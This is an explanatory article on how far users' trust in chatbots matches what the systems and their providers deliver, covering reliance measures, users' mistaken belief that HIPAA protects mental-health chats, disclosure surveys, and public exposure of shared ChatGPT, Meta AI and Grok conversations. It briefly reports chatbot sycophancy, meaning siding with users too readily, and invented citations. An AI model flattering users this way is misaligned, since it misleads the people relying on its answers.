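# Trust calibration in conversational AI: what users believe chatbots guarantee and what they deliver

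## What trust calibration means and how it is measured

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how trustworthy the system is. The idea comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Researchers in the field wanted to know why pilots and plant operators relied too heavily on some automatic controls and switched others off. The idea applies equally to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people ask for medical and legal advice and tell things they would tell few others. Overtrust can lead users to act on a false answer or reveal a secret, and undertrust can lead them to pass up sound help. The right level of trust depends on the task, and for a good system it may be very high.

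### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a feeling and an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that studies of AI advice still cite for its definitions, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following an answer, handing over a task or typing in a secret. Trustworthiness consists of what the system and the company behind it actually do, and what a user can hold them to.

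Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

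Experiments show only a loose link between stated trust and behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of whether people withhold private information from chatbots or accept everything they say.

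### From pumps and autopilots to a framework

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace calibrated trust to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who used it to mean trust that matches a system's real capabilities and performance. Much of the early experimental work used a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a version that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, in which participants ran two pumps and a heater, each by hand or on automatic, for 60 trials over three days. They rated their trust after every trial. A pump failed on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure.

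Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one with no effect on the plant's output. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they watched it, so people supervising a reliable machine may miss its rare failures. These findings call for some caution because FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as failed.

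In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people go wrong in relying on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. (They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it.) They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one, it will sound about eleven times in 1,000 hours, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who understandably learns to ignore the alarm will miss the real fault.

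Lee and See open with accidents and losses caused by trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

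Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a user's trust in a system and the system's capability. A user who expects a chatbot to answer nine in ten tax questions correctly overtrusts it if it gets only six in ten right. They define resolution as how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. If three chatbots answer 50%, 80% and 95% of tax questions correctly and a user expects 75% from each, that expectation is right on average but doesn't help the user choose between them.

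Specificity is how closely a user's trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone with high functional specificity lets a chatbot summarise a contract but looks up every court case it cites, because the chatbot may be good at one job and bad at the other. Someone with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change, believing the chatbot about today's train times while its web search is working but not when the search is off. The pasteurisation participants showed some temporal specificity when their trust fell straight after a fault.

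A trusting disposition is not necessarily a fault. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which the people who scored highest on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they see.

### Four things a user may take for a guarantee

Lee and See measure trust against capability, but a chatbot's user also depends on the company that stores the conversation and on the law that decides who else may demand it. Four grounds for confidence are easy to confuse, and one question can involve all of them. For example, a tenant might paste a lease into a chatbot and ask whether the landlord can really evict on ten days' notice. The facts in the right-hand column are invented for this example.

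| Ground for confidence | What the tenant believes | What is so in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual performance | The answer is probably right | The chatbot gets nine in ten such questions right |
| A provider's promise | The company will not train its models on the lease | The company's terms promise this |
| A technical limit | Nobody at the company is able to read the chat | Staff can open stored chats |
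| A legal protection | The landlord's lawyer cannot obtain the chat | No privilege covers it |

The tenant is right about the answer's quality and about training, but wrong about who can read the chat. A single score for "trust in the chatbot" would be meaningless because it would average these separate beliefs.

The grounds also fail in different ways. Usual performance is not a guarantee, so the one tenant in ten who gets a wrong answer may have no broken promise to point to. A provider's promise binds the provider, but not a court or a thief, and it holds only within its wording and for as long as the terms stay the same. A technical limit holds regardless of anyone's intentions. If the company has no key to an encrypted chat, its staff cannot read it. Privilege is the legal rule that keeps certain communications, such as those between client and lawyer, from being demanded as evidence.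 It applies to outsiders who never promised the user anything, and its reach depends on the law, not on the chatbot's settings.

Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. People who can observe only one of these infer the rest, which may explain why they move from one ground for trust to another. A tenant who has had a dozen sensible answers from a chatbot can easily conclude that the whole service is well run and designed to serve the tenant's interests, but good answers don't show how long the company keeps a chat.

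### Measuring appropriate reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system cannot show whether they use it well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how people take AI advice and found no agreed measure. Ten experiments used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts how often people end up accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. This count does not distinguish people who already held the AI's answer from people whom the AI persuaded.

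Another ten studies used a method from Schemmer and colleagues, which gets round this by asking for a decision before the advice arrives. The participant answers, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Cases where the two agreed at the start drop out, since nobody can tell from them who relied on whom. Two ratios describe what is left:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
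- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

A perfect score is 1 for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 40 decisions. In 30 of them, the AI is right and the person is initially wrong. The person switches to the AI's answer in 27 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 0.9. In the other 10, the AI is wrong and the person is initially right. The person keeps their answer in only 2 of those, so their relative self-reliance is 0.2.

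High trust helped this person where the AI was right and hurt them where it was wrong. Their score rose from 10 right answers before the advice to 29 after it, which looks like a success if only final accuracy is counted. But they abandoned 8 of the 10 answers they had right, and they would have scored 30 by copying the AI every time. Under a test from Schemmer and colleagues, a person adds something to the AI only if they keep more of their own right answers against wrong advice than they reject right answers from the AI. This person kept 2 (0.2 × 10) and rejected 3 (0.1 × 30), so they did not pass.

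The mix of cases matters as much as the ratios. If the AI were right in 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 30, the same two ratios would reduce the person's correct answers from 30 to 15.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little but were good at resisting its mistakes. The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second is doubtful. A self-reliance of 72% means that people accepted wrong advice 28% of the time, nearly as often as they accepted right advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to change their answers than an ability to spot the AI's mistakes. When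 the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the gap widened slightly, with people accepting right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time.

Participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, as in the worked example, although both effects were small. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples also moved the ratios in opposite directions, making people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A designer who reported only one ratio could present this result as a clear success or a clear failure.

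*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance has no formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. One difficulty is that the definition counts following wrong advice as over-reliance, even though a sensible person with no way to spot the error might have done well to follow it. The paper instead defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. It treats the ability to tell good signals from bad separately, and uses a rational decision-maker's expected payoff as the benchmark. Schemmer and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average, and cannot score perfectly on both ratios.

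The method also fits chatbots poorly. Few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, and doing so may make them more careful or anchor them to their first thought. Most of the evidence also comes from artificial settings. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI. The ratios can be calculated only for questions with a right answer, so they can't be used to score a belief about confidentiality. A researcher has to compare that belief with the provider's terms, how the system is built and the law.

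### Why conversation may change how trust forms

Operators usually learn to use an industrial machine through training, written procedures and repeated checks, whereas users judge a chatbot mostly from cues in the conversation. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that trust in chatbots is therefore often "higher, faster, and less calibrated" than trust in industrial automation.

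People tend to take fluent prose, which is grammatical, relevant and smoothly connected, as a sign of intelligence and reliability. This is a form of the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others. The inference has some merit with a human adviser, because people who do not know a subject often hesitate, but a chatbot can be wrong without hesitating. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) draws on earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking closely whether they were accurate or coherent.

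A human-like manner adds to this because users credit a program that expresses sympathy with intentions and competence. Gulati and Oliver trace the pattern back to ELIZA, a simple conversational program of the 1960s. They suggest the absence of a face may also contribute, since a person typing into a text box feels less observed and may disclose more. This is conjecture, but it matters for privacy because the comfort comes from the form of the exchange, not from any protection.

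Gulati and Oliver list sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to side with its user, among the things that create a misleading sense of trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If so, users are less likely to check a chatbot that agrees with them too readily.

These tendencies add to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output even when other information conflicts with it. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom can make either error.

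Gulati and Oliver conclude that users should think of chatbots as skilled salespeople working for whoever deploys them. In Lee and See's terms, this is a claim about purpose. It is a fair warning to anyone who takes politeness as a sign of goodwill, but it is overstated. A company that sells subscriptions has some interest in accurate answers, since customers who catch enough mistakes can leave.

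Gulati and Oliver's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements, and they call for research to quantify the gap. A large literature points away from their claim about trust and towards algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Matej Hrkalovic et al. (2026) describe the evidence on social and relational decisions as limited and mixed, with some studies finding that people distrust AI in these decisions and do not rely on it. The participants who judged hotel reviews ignored correct advice about 70% of the time.

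Surveys of chatbot users also find only moderate trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Computer science students averaged 3.29 and the rest 3.11, both a little above the midpoint. Frequent users trusted it more than infrequent ones (3.43 against 2.85), though the survey cannot show whether use increases trust or trust increases use. Students who said they understood how such models work trusted it less. Perceived expertise significantly predicted trust, but human-likeness did not. The second result counts against part of Gulati and Oliver's account, though not decisively, because people may not notice or admit that a friendly tone has swayed them.

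The evidence does not establish "higher" as a general claim. The comparisons use different baselines, since Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots with industrial machines, while studies of algorithm aversion compare algorithms with human advisers. A person could trust a chatbot more than a pump but less than a doctor. There is hardly any evidence for or against "faster". The four students Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed differed. One initially trusted ChatGPT to gather information but stopped when the references it gave turned out not to exist, while another grew more confident as the answers he checked proved close enough.

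"Less calibrated" is the best description because it covers errors in both directions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice only about 40% of the time, which shows overtrust, and the hotel-review experiment suggests that undertrust also occurs. For chatbots, the calibration gap compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and measures how much less closely people's confidence matches the answers' accuracy.

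### Can one level of trust fit a chatbot?

One objection to the idea of calibrated trust in a chatbot is that the system has no single level of trustworthiness for a user to match. A thermostat has one job, so it makes sense to ask how far to trust it. A chatbot may correct spelling almost perfectly, explain a tax rule fairly well and invent a court case, all in the same conversation. Any single level of trust will be too low for the spelling and too high for the court case.

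In Lee and See's framework, good calibration means matching trust to each function rather than to the machine as a whole, and users seem able to do this to some extent. In the pasteurisation plant study, distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component. The Edinburgh students likewise trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and generating citations.

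Calibrating trust separately for each task asks a lot of the user. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish component-specific trust, where a failure lowers trust only in the part that failed, from system-wide trust, where one failure lowers trust in the whole system. They treat which kind people adopt with multi-part systems as an open question. A car's cruise control has its own switch, but a chatbot handles spelling, tax and case law through the same text box and in the same assured tone, so users have to distinguish between tasks without help from the interface.

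Users may not fully separate their trust in ChatGPT for particular tasks from their trust in it overall. Bouyzourn and Birch found that students had low trust in ChatGPT's citations, but those who trusted the citations more also tended to trust ChatGPT more overall. This was the strongest such link in the survey. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret it as automation bias, but it could as easily mean that a general opinion of ChatGPT influences the ratings of each task, which would be low functional specificity.

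Users also get uneven feedback on whether their trust was justified. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and a student can look up a reference. A tenant who asks about the notice period in a lease may act on a wrong answer and never learn that it was wrong. The tenant is even less likely to find out who has read the chat.

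## Users who thought their chats had a therapist's confidentiality

Some people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot believe the law protects the conversation as it would a therapy session. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American users for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* and found that seven mistakenly thought HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered their chats. HIPAA does not apply to most chatbot services.

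The interviews took place in August and September 2024. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Most used ChatGPT. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials because it might have attracted people who were already worried about it. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked how and why participants used the chatbot, and only later asked where they thought their data went, what they did to protect it and what protection they expected.

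Participants gave different reasons for expecting legal protection. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have the procedures and laws that go with it, "like HIPAA". A woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed the terms she had clicked through for ChatGPT contained something similar. Another man thought the same laws should apply because health information is sensitive whoever receives it.

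Seventeen of the 21 participants had only vague notions of how companies stored or used their data. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and only five had tried to. One participant's vague notion was roughly right, though. She had once helped train AI systems and supposed that companies pooled her chats to refine their models, as many do.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, protects health information only in certain hands. HHS's *Covered Entities*, a page from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists two groups that must comply:

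- **Covered entities** are health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and providers such as doctors, psychologists and pharmacies. Providers count only if they send information electronically for certain transactions, such as billing.
- **Business associates** are outside firms that work for a covered entity under a written contract. CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?* gives the example of an administrator that helps a health plan to process claims.

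HHS notes that it cannot use HIPAA's privacy rule to regulate employers or life insurers, although both may hold a good deal of health information. Even a psychologist who takes only cash and never bills electronically may fall outside HIPAA. That psychologist still owes clients the profession's duty of confidentiality, and privilege may keep their sessions out of court. A therapist's confidentiality therefore rests on several rules, including HIPAA.

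Under HIPAA, a person using a chatbot at home is not a covered entity, so the company that runs the chatbot is not working for one. MedCity News (2026) suggests that a business associate contract with a consumer would therefore be meaningless, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer one. The consumer's protection comes from the company's privacy policy and terms of service.

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a product built for health questions. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that it lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* states that HIPAA does not apply to it, because OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. A hospital must still protect its own copy of a record, but HIPAA does not cover the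 copy that a patient uploads.

OpenAI signs business associate agreements with customers that are health organisations, and its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists what the agreements cover. Its *HIPAA Guide*, which applies to some of these customers, forbids them to open accounts directly for patients or their families. A nurse's note about a panic attack, typed into a clinic's account, may therefore have a protection that the patient's own description of the attack lacks, even if the same model processes both.

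When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said it did not train its foundation models on conversations there, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*. The commitment in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* is narrower. OpenAI does not train those models on records synced from connected accounts, but it may use conversations that refer to the records to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

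Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had warned of this kind of change. She says in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that only OpenAI's own promises bind it and that it can change its terms at any time. This is slightly overstated, since some states have privacy laws, such as California's, which lets residents opt out of certain sales of their data. But a user has to know about that right and exercise it, whereas a therapist's client is protected without doing anything.

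### Empathy and accountability

Kwesi and colleagues think that users mistake human-like empathy for human-like accountability. A therapist has a legal duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence for breaching it. A chatbot can imitate a therapist's kind listening, and users may assume that it has the same duties. As evidence, the researchers note that participants often called their chats "personalized" or nonjudgmental and told chatbots the sort of thing they would tell a therapist.

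The explanation is plausible, but the interviews support it only weakly. The participants who expected legal protection talked about databases, paperwork and the sensitivity of health information, not about the chatbot's warmth. Some opened up because the chatbot was unlike a person. One woman felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it could not judge her, and one man preferred a chatbot to therapists because he thought they held back help to sell more appointments.

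People also made similar mistakes before chatbots became fluent. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. A privacy policy doesn't have a warm manner, so people may simply expect sensitive information to be protected wherever it goes. An experiment could separate this explanation from the effect of a chatbot's warmth by giving some people a warm chatbot and others a curt one, then asking both groups what the law protects.

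The researchers' second idea is "intangible vulnerability". They argue that people see emotional disclosures as personal but struggle to imagine how anyone could exploit them, so they guard them less carefully than a card number or a home address. Unlike a stolen card, a leaked disclosure can't be cancelled and replaced. One man told his chatbot about struggles with his weight because he did not want to burden his wife with them. He worried about hackers mainly if they might get his credit card details or find out about his children's school.

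Not everyone assumed their chats had a therapist's confidentiality. Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, and one woman felt less safe the more deeply she discussed her feelings. The assumption better explains how participants responded to their worries. Those who feared hackers often left out identifying details, while those who feared employers or insurers seldom took precautions.

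### What 21 interviews can show

A small interview study is a good way to discover which beliefs exist and how people arrive at them. If one user in ten holds a belief, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 21 randomly chosen users will hold it. Kwesi and colleagues stopped finding new themes after 17 interviews, which suggests they had heard most of what users like these had to say.

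The study cannot show how common a belief is. Seven people out of 21 would be consistent with a true share of about 17% to 55% even if the sample were random, which it was not. The researchers acknowledge that Prolific's users tend to be younger and more at ease with technology. They also had no chat logs to check participants' accounts against.

It is also hard to know how firmly the seven held their belief. Someone who has never thought about the law may guess when an interviewer brings it up, and "I assume" is weaker than a conviction that has guided months of disclosures. The researchers report that no participant wanted to stop using their chatbot, but they recruited only people who used one at least monthly, which excluded anyone who had already quit over privacy.

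### Disclosure despite distrust

Larger surveys suggest that many users are wary. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. They used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

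Respondents rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The statement that their chats would stay private scored 40 on average, and the statement that they had privacy concerns about ChatGPT scored 63.6. Some 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They still discussed private matters with ChatGPT:

| Topic | Share of respondents who discussed it |
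|---|---|
| Health or wellness | 47% |
| Personal finances | 35% |
| Mental health | 27% |
| Legal guidance | 13% |

An average of 40 indicates mild distrust, but the answers varied widely (standard deviation 27.6), so a sizeable minority probably did expect privacy. The topics are also broad, since "health or wellness" could mean a cancer diagnosis or a stretching routine. The averages do not show whether the people who distrusted ChatGPT were the ones who confided in it.

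KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. About a third had used AI for health information, and 41% of those had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Among people who had shared medical information with AI, 65% were concerned about its privacy, compared with 77% of the public.

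Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US users for *From Awareness to Practice* (presented in February 2026 at USEC, a symposium on usable security and privacy) and found stronger distrust. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 1.98 to the statement that they were confident chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly. About 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information. The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and the sample was younger and better educated than the US population. They asked participants about their comfort, not what they had typed.

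Their results also bear on intangible vulnerability. About 95% of participants were reluctant to share a credit card number and 70% to share medical information. Kwesi and colleagues would predict more reluctance about the credit card number, but most participants were protective of their medical information too. Tran and colleagues' respondents also placed their health among the most sensitive kinds of information.

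Tran and colleagues then tested what makes sharing chats acceptable. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to a hospital, an insurer, a technology company or some other recipient, for various purposes and under various safeguards. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, scenarios in which the user was not told about the data collection scored about four points lower than those in which the user was first asked for consent. Anonymising the chats and removing personal details also raised scores a little, but the choice of recipient made no detectable difference.

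HIPAA's protection depends almost entirely on who holds the information, but people who judge data sharing by consent and anonymity may not think to ask whether a chatbot company counts as a health provider. However, the scenarios varied seven things at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed small effects.

DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools and runs its own private AI chat service, so it gains when people worry about other chatbots. Its survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. It also reports that 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The 53% figure measures ignorance rather than false belief, since a person who isn't sure whether a company trains on chats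 has not been relying on a promise that it won't.

### False belief, resignation or a considered trade

People might confide in a chatbot because they wrongly think the law protects them, because they have given up on privacy, or because they think the help is worth the risk. Kwesi and colleagues found all three reasons in their interviews. Ten participants took precautions, such as leaving out names and dates. Among the eleven who did not, five had given up on privacy, and seven saw possible harm but put immediate relief first. Five hoped their data would improve AI and so help other people. Several evidently gave more than one reason.

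One person can also fit more than one description. The woman who assumed that ChatGPT's terms resembled her therapists' paperwork also said she put immediate help ahead of distant risks, so she was accepting a tradeoff whose terms she had misunderstood.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that many users know the risks. They interviewed 18 US adults who already used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants named privacy, dependency and flattery as risks but kept using chatbots, often because therapy cost too much or friends were unavailable. One said that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit. Participants who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or careful.

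Vecchione and colleagues call this a constrained choice and argue that users lack options more than information. If so, a notice explaining that HIPAA does not apply would do little for someone who cannot afford a therapist. The researchers state that they began the study believing AI governance was inadequate for this kind of use. Their sample is as small as Kwesi and colleagues', and it also consists of people who had not given up chatbots.

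These explanations have different consequences for calibration. A user with a false belief overtrusts the service. Someone making an informed trade may have well-calibrated trust and still be in a bad position. A resigned user may trust too little. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study thought that whoever was behind ChatGPT probably sold anything she said about her mental health. If a provider does not sell chats, a user who believes this may ignore settings that would help or withhold details that would improve the advice.

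What people say in interviews will not settle which explanation is right, because "I know it's risky, but it helps" can express either resignation or a real calculation. A better test would change what users know, or what they face, and then watch what they disclose:

| Why the user confides | On learning that HIPAA does not apply | On learning that the provider will start sharing chats with insurers |
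|---|---|---|
| False belief | Shares less | Shares less |
| Resignation | Carries on | Carries on, having expected as much |
| Considered trade | Carries on, having known already | Shares less, because the price has risen |

Researchers would need to record what people believed and how sure they were, then randomly choose who receives the news. They could not ethically expose real secrets to insurers, but they could offer services whose privacy terms really differ. They could also offer some users affordable therapy. If those users stopped confiding in the chatbot, that would support Vecchione and colleagues' view that people disclose to chatbots because they lack alternatives.

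In an earlier experiment, reported in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave 41 people a simple scripted chatbot and assured them that the researchers would anonymise their answers and not share them with outside AI companies. Even participants who knew about privacy risks did not consistently hold back. But everyone received the same assurance, so the experiment cannot show whether it changed their behaviour. Also, the questions were about pets, graduations and morning routines, which few people keep secret.

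### What a chat reveals without a name

To make a considered trade, users also need some idea of what they are giving away. Many careful users leave out their names, and Kwesi and colleagues found that people who took such precautions felt far more comfortable disclosing their feelings. But a language model can often infer personal facts that users never stated. If users underestimate this, a weak precaution could lead them to reveal more than they would have without it.

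Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people anticipate what a model can infer from text. They showed 240 US adults short texts from which a model could infer one personal attribute, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Each participant saw four texts and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. More than 60% spotted clues to location or relationship status, but only 21% spotted clues to occupation.

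Participants also made the opposite mistake, expecting a model to infer things it could not. They averaged 0.58 out of 1 on a score that weighted both kinds of error equally. Answering "likely" to everything would have scored 0.5.

The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One writer replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which hid the qualification. Another changed a taxi driver's remark about driving people around into one about giving them rides, but the model could still infer the job. Rewording was the most common approach, but it worked only 37% of the time in the sample the researchers analysed. Replacing a specific detail with a general one worked 67% of the time.

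ChatGPT did better, succeeding 50% of the time, but anyone who uses it to disguise a text has to give it the original. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details, mainly explicit identifiers such as names, succeeded at most 24% of the time on the texts where it found something to remove.

The texts were synthetic online comments, not the participants' own chats, and participants knew that each contained something to find. People talking about their own troubles are less likely to look for clues, and a long conversation contains many more clues than a single comment. Models have also improved since the experiment in mid-2025, so some rewrites that worked then might fail now.

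One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study disguised herself more inventively, by asking her chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. She was between 65 and 74, so the character still had her sex and roughly her age.

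## Public links and human readers: two ChatGPT practices users did not expect

Two ChatGPT practices exposed conversations to readers other than the hackers, employers and insurers people tend to picture when they worry about chat privacy. In July 2025, journalists found that chats people had shared by link were appearing in Google searches. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read and rate real conversations. Neither case involved a breach of OpenAI's systems, and in both, users had a setting that would have kept their chats from those readers.

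### The box under the link

ChatGPT lets users turn a conversation into a web page and send the address to someone else. In mid-2025, when a user created a link, a window displayed "Public link created" and the address, with a button to copy it. The window also had an optional, unchecked box labeled "Make this chat discoverable" and, in smaller type, "Allows it to be shown in web searches".

If the user left the box empty, the page was public, but strangers could not guess its address, so in practice only people who had the link could open it. Search engines keep an index of web pages, and a website can ask them to leave some pages out. Ticking the box let search engines include the chat in their index, so a stranger could find it by searching for words it contained.

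Fast Company reported at the end of July that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. None directly identified its author, but several contained details that would help a reader do so (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). The true total was far higher, as 404 Media reported days later that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000.

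OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", then removed the option within days. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the option a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations, and said it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI also began removing the pages from search results, but this did not affect copies other people had already saved.

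### Was the box clear enough?

Plenty of commentators were baffled that anyone could have misunderstood. The box was empty to begin with, so no chat reached Google unless its author ticked it, and the small type mentioned web searches. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, thinks the confusion was reasonable. He lists what a user had to understand:

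- what a web address is, and that a page can have one that strangers cannot guess but anyone who receives it can open;
- what a search engine is;
- that "web searches" meant Google and its rivals, not a search box inside ChatGPT;
- that search engines keep indexes, which can include some pages and leave out others;
- that a site like ChatGPT can control whether its pages go into those indexes;
- that anyone who finds the page through a search can read all of it.

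Users don't need to understand everything on the list. Someone who has never heard of an index can still grasp that strangers might find the chat on Google. Willison's other arguments are better. People hurry through any window that interrupts their task, which here was copying a link. And hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a user could sensibly conclude that the box must do something else. The window may have encouraged that conclusion by calling the link public before the user had ticked anything. Fast Company raised the possibility that some people ticked the box only to send the chat to friends or family.

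It is unclear how many people ticked it by mistake. The main evidence is the chats themselves, some of which are so private that the users are unlikely to have published them on purpose. Other users may well have wanted an audience.

Even if nearly everyone understood the box, it could have done a lot of damage. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users. If 1% of them shared a chat, and 1% of those ticked the box by mistake, 70,000 people would have published a conversation they meant to keep among friends. A designer who tested the window on 100 people would expect to see one mistake and might reasonably call it clear.

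### Meta AI's feed and Grok's links

Willison considers Meta AI's app a much worse case, although he admires the wording of its sharing window. The window had a "Post to feed" button, with an explanation that the feed was public and anyone could see the conversation. A separate option created a link for specific people. In June 2025 the website Futurism reported that users were publishing humiliating secrets through the app without realising it.

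The timing weakens this as evidence that plain words are not enough. Willison took his screenshot in August and notes that Meta might have changed the text recently, so the people who embarrassed themselves in June may have seen vaguer wording.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users no choice about whether search engines could index their shared conversations. Forbes reported in August 2025 that pressing Grok's share button created a link and also opened the page to search engines, without telling the user. Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

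| Chatbot | What made the chat public | What the user could read at that point |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Creating a link, then ticking a box | "Allows it to be shown in web searches" |
| Meta AI | Pressing "Post to feed" | That anyone could see the conversation (wording of August 2025) |
| Grok | Pressing the share button | Nothing about search engines |

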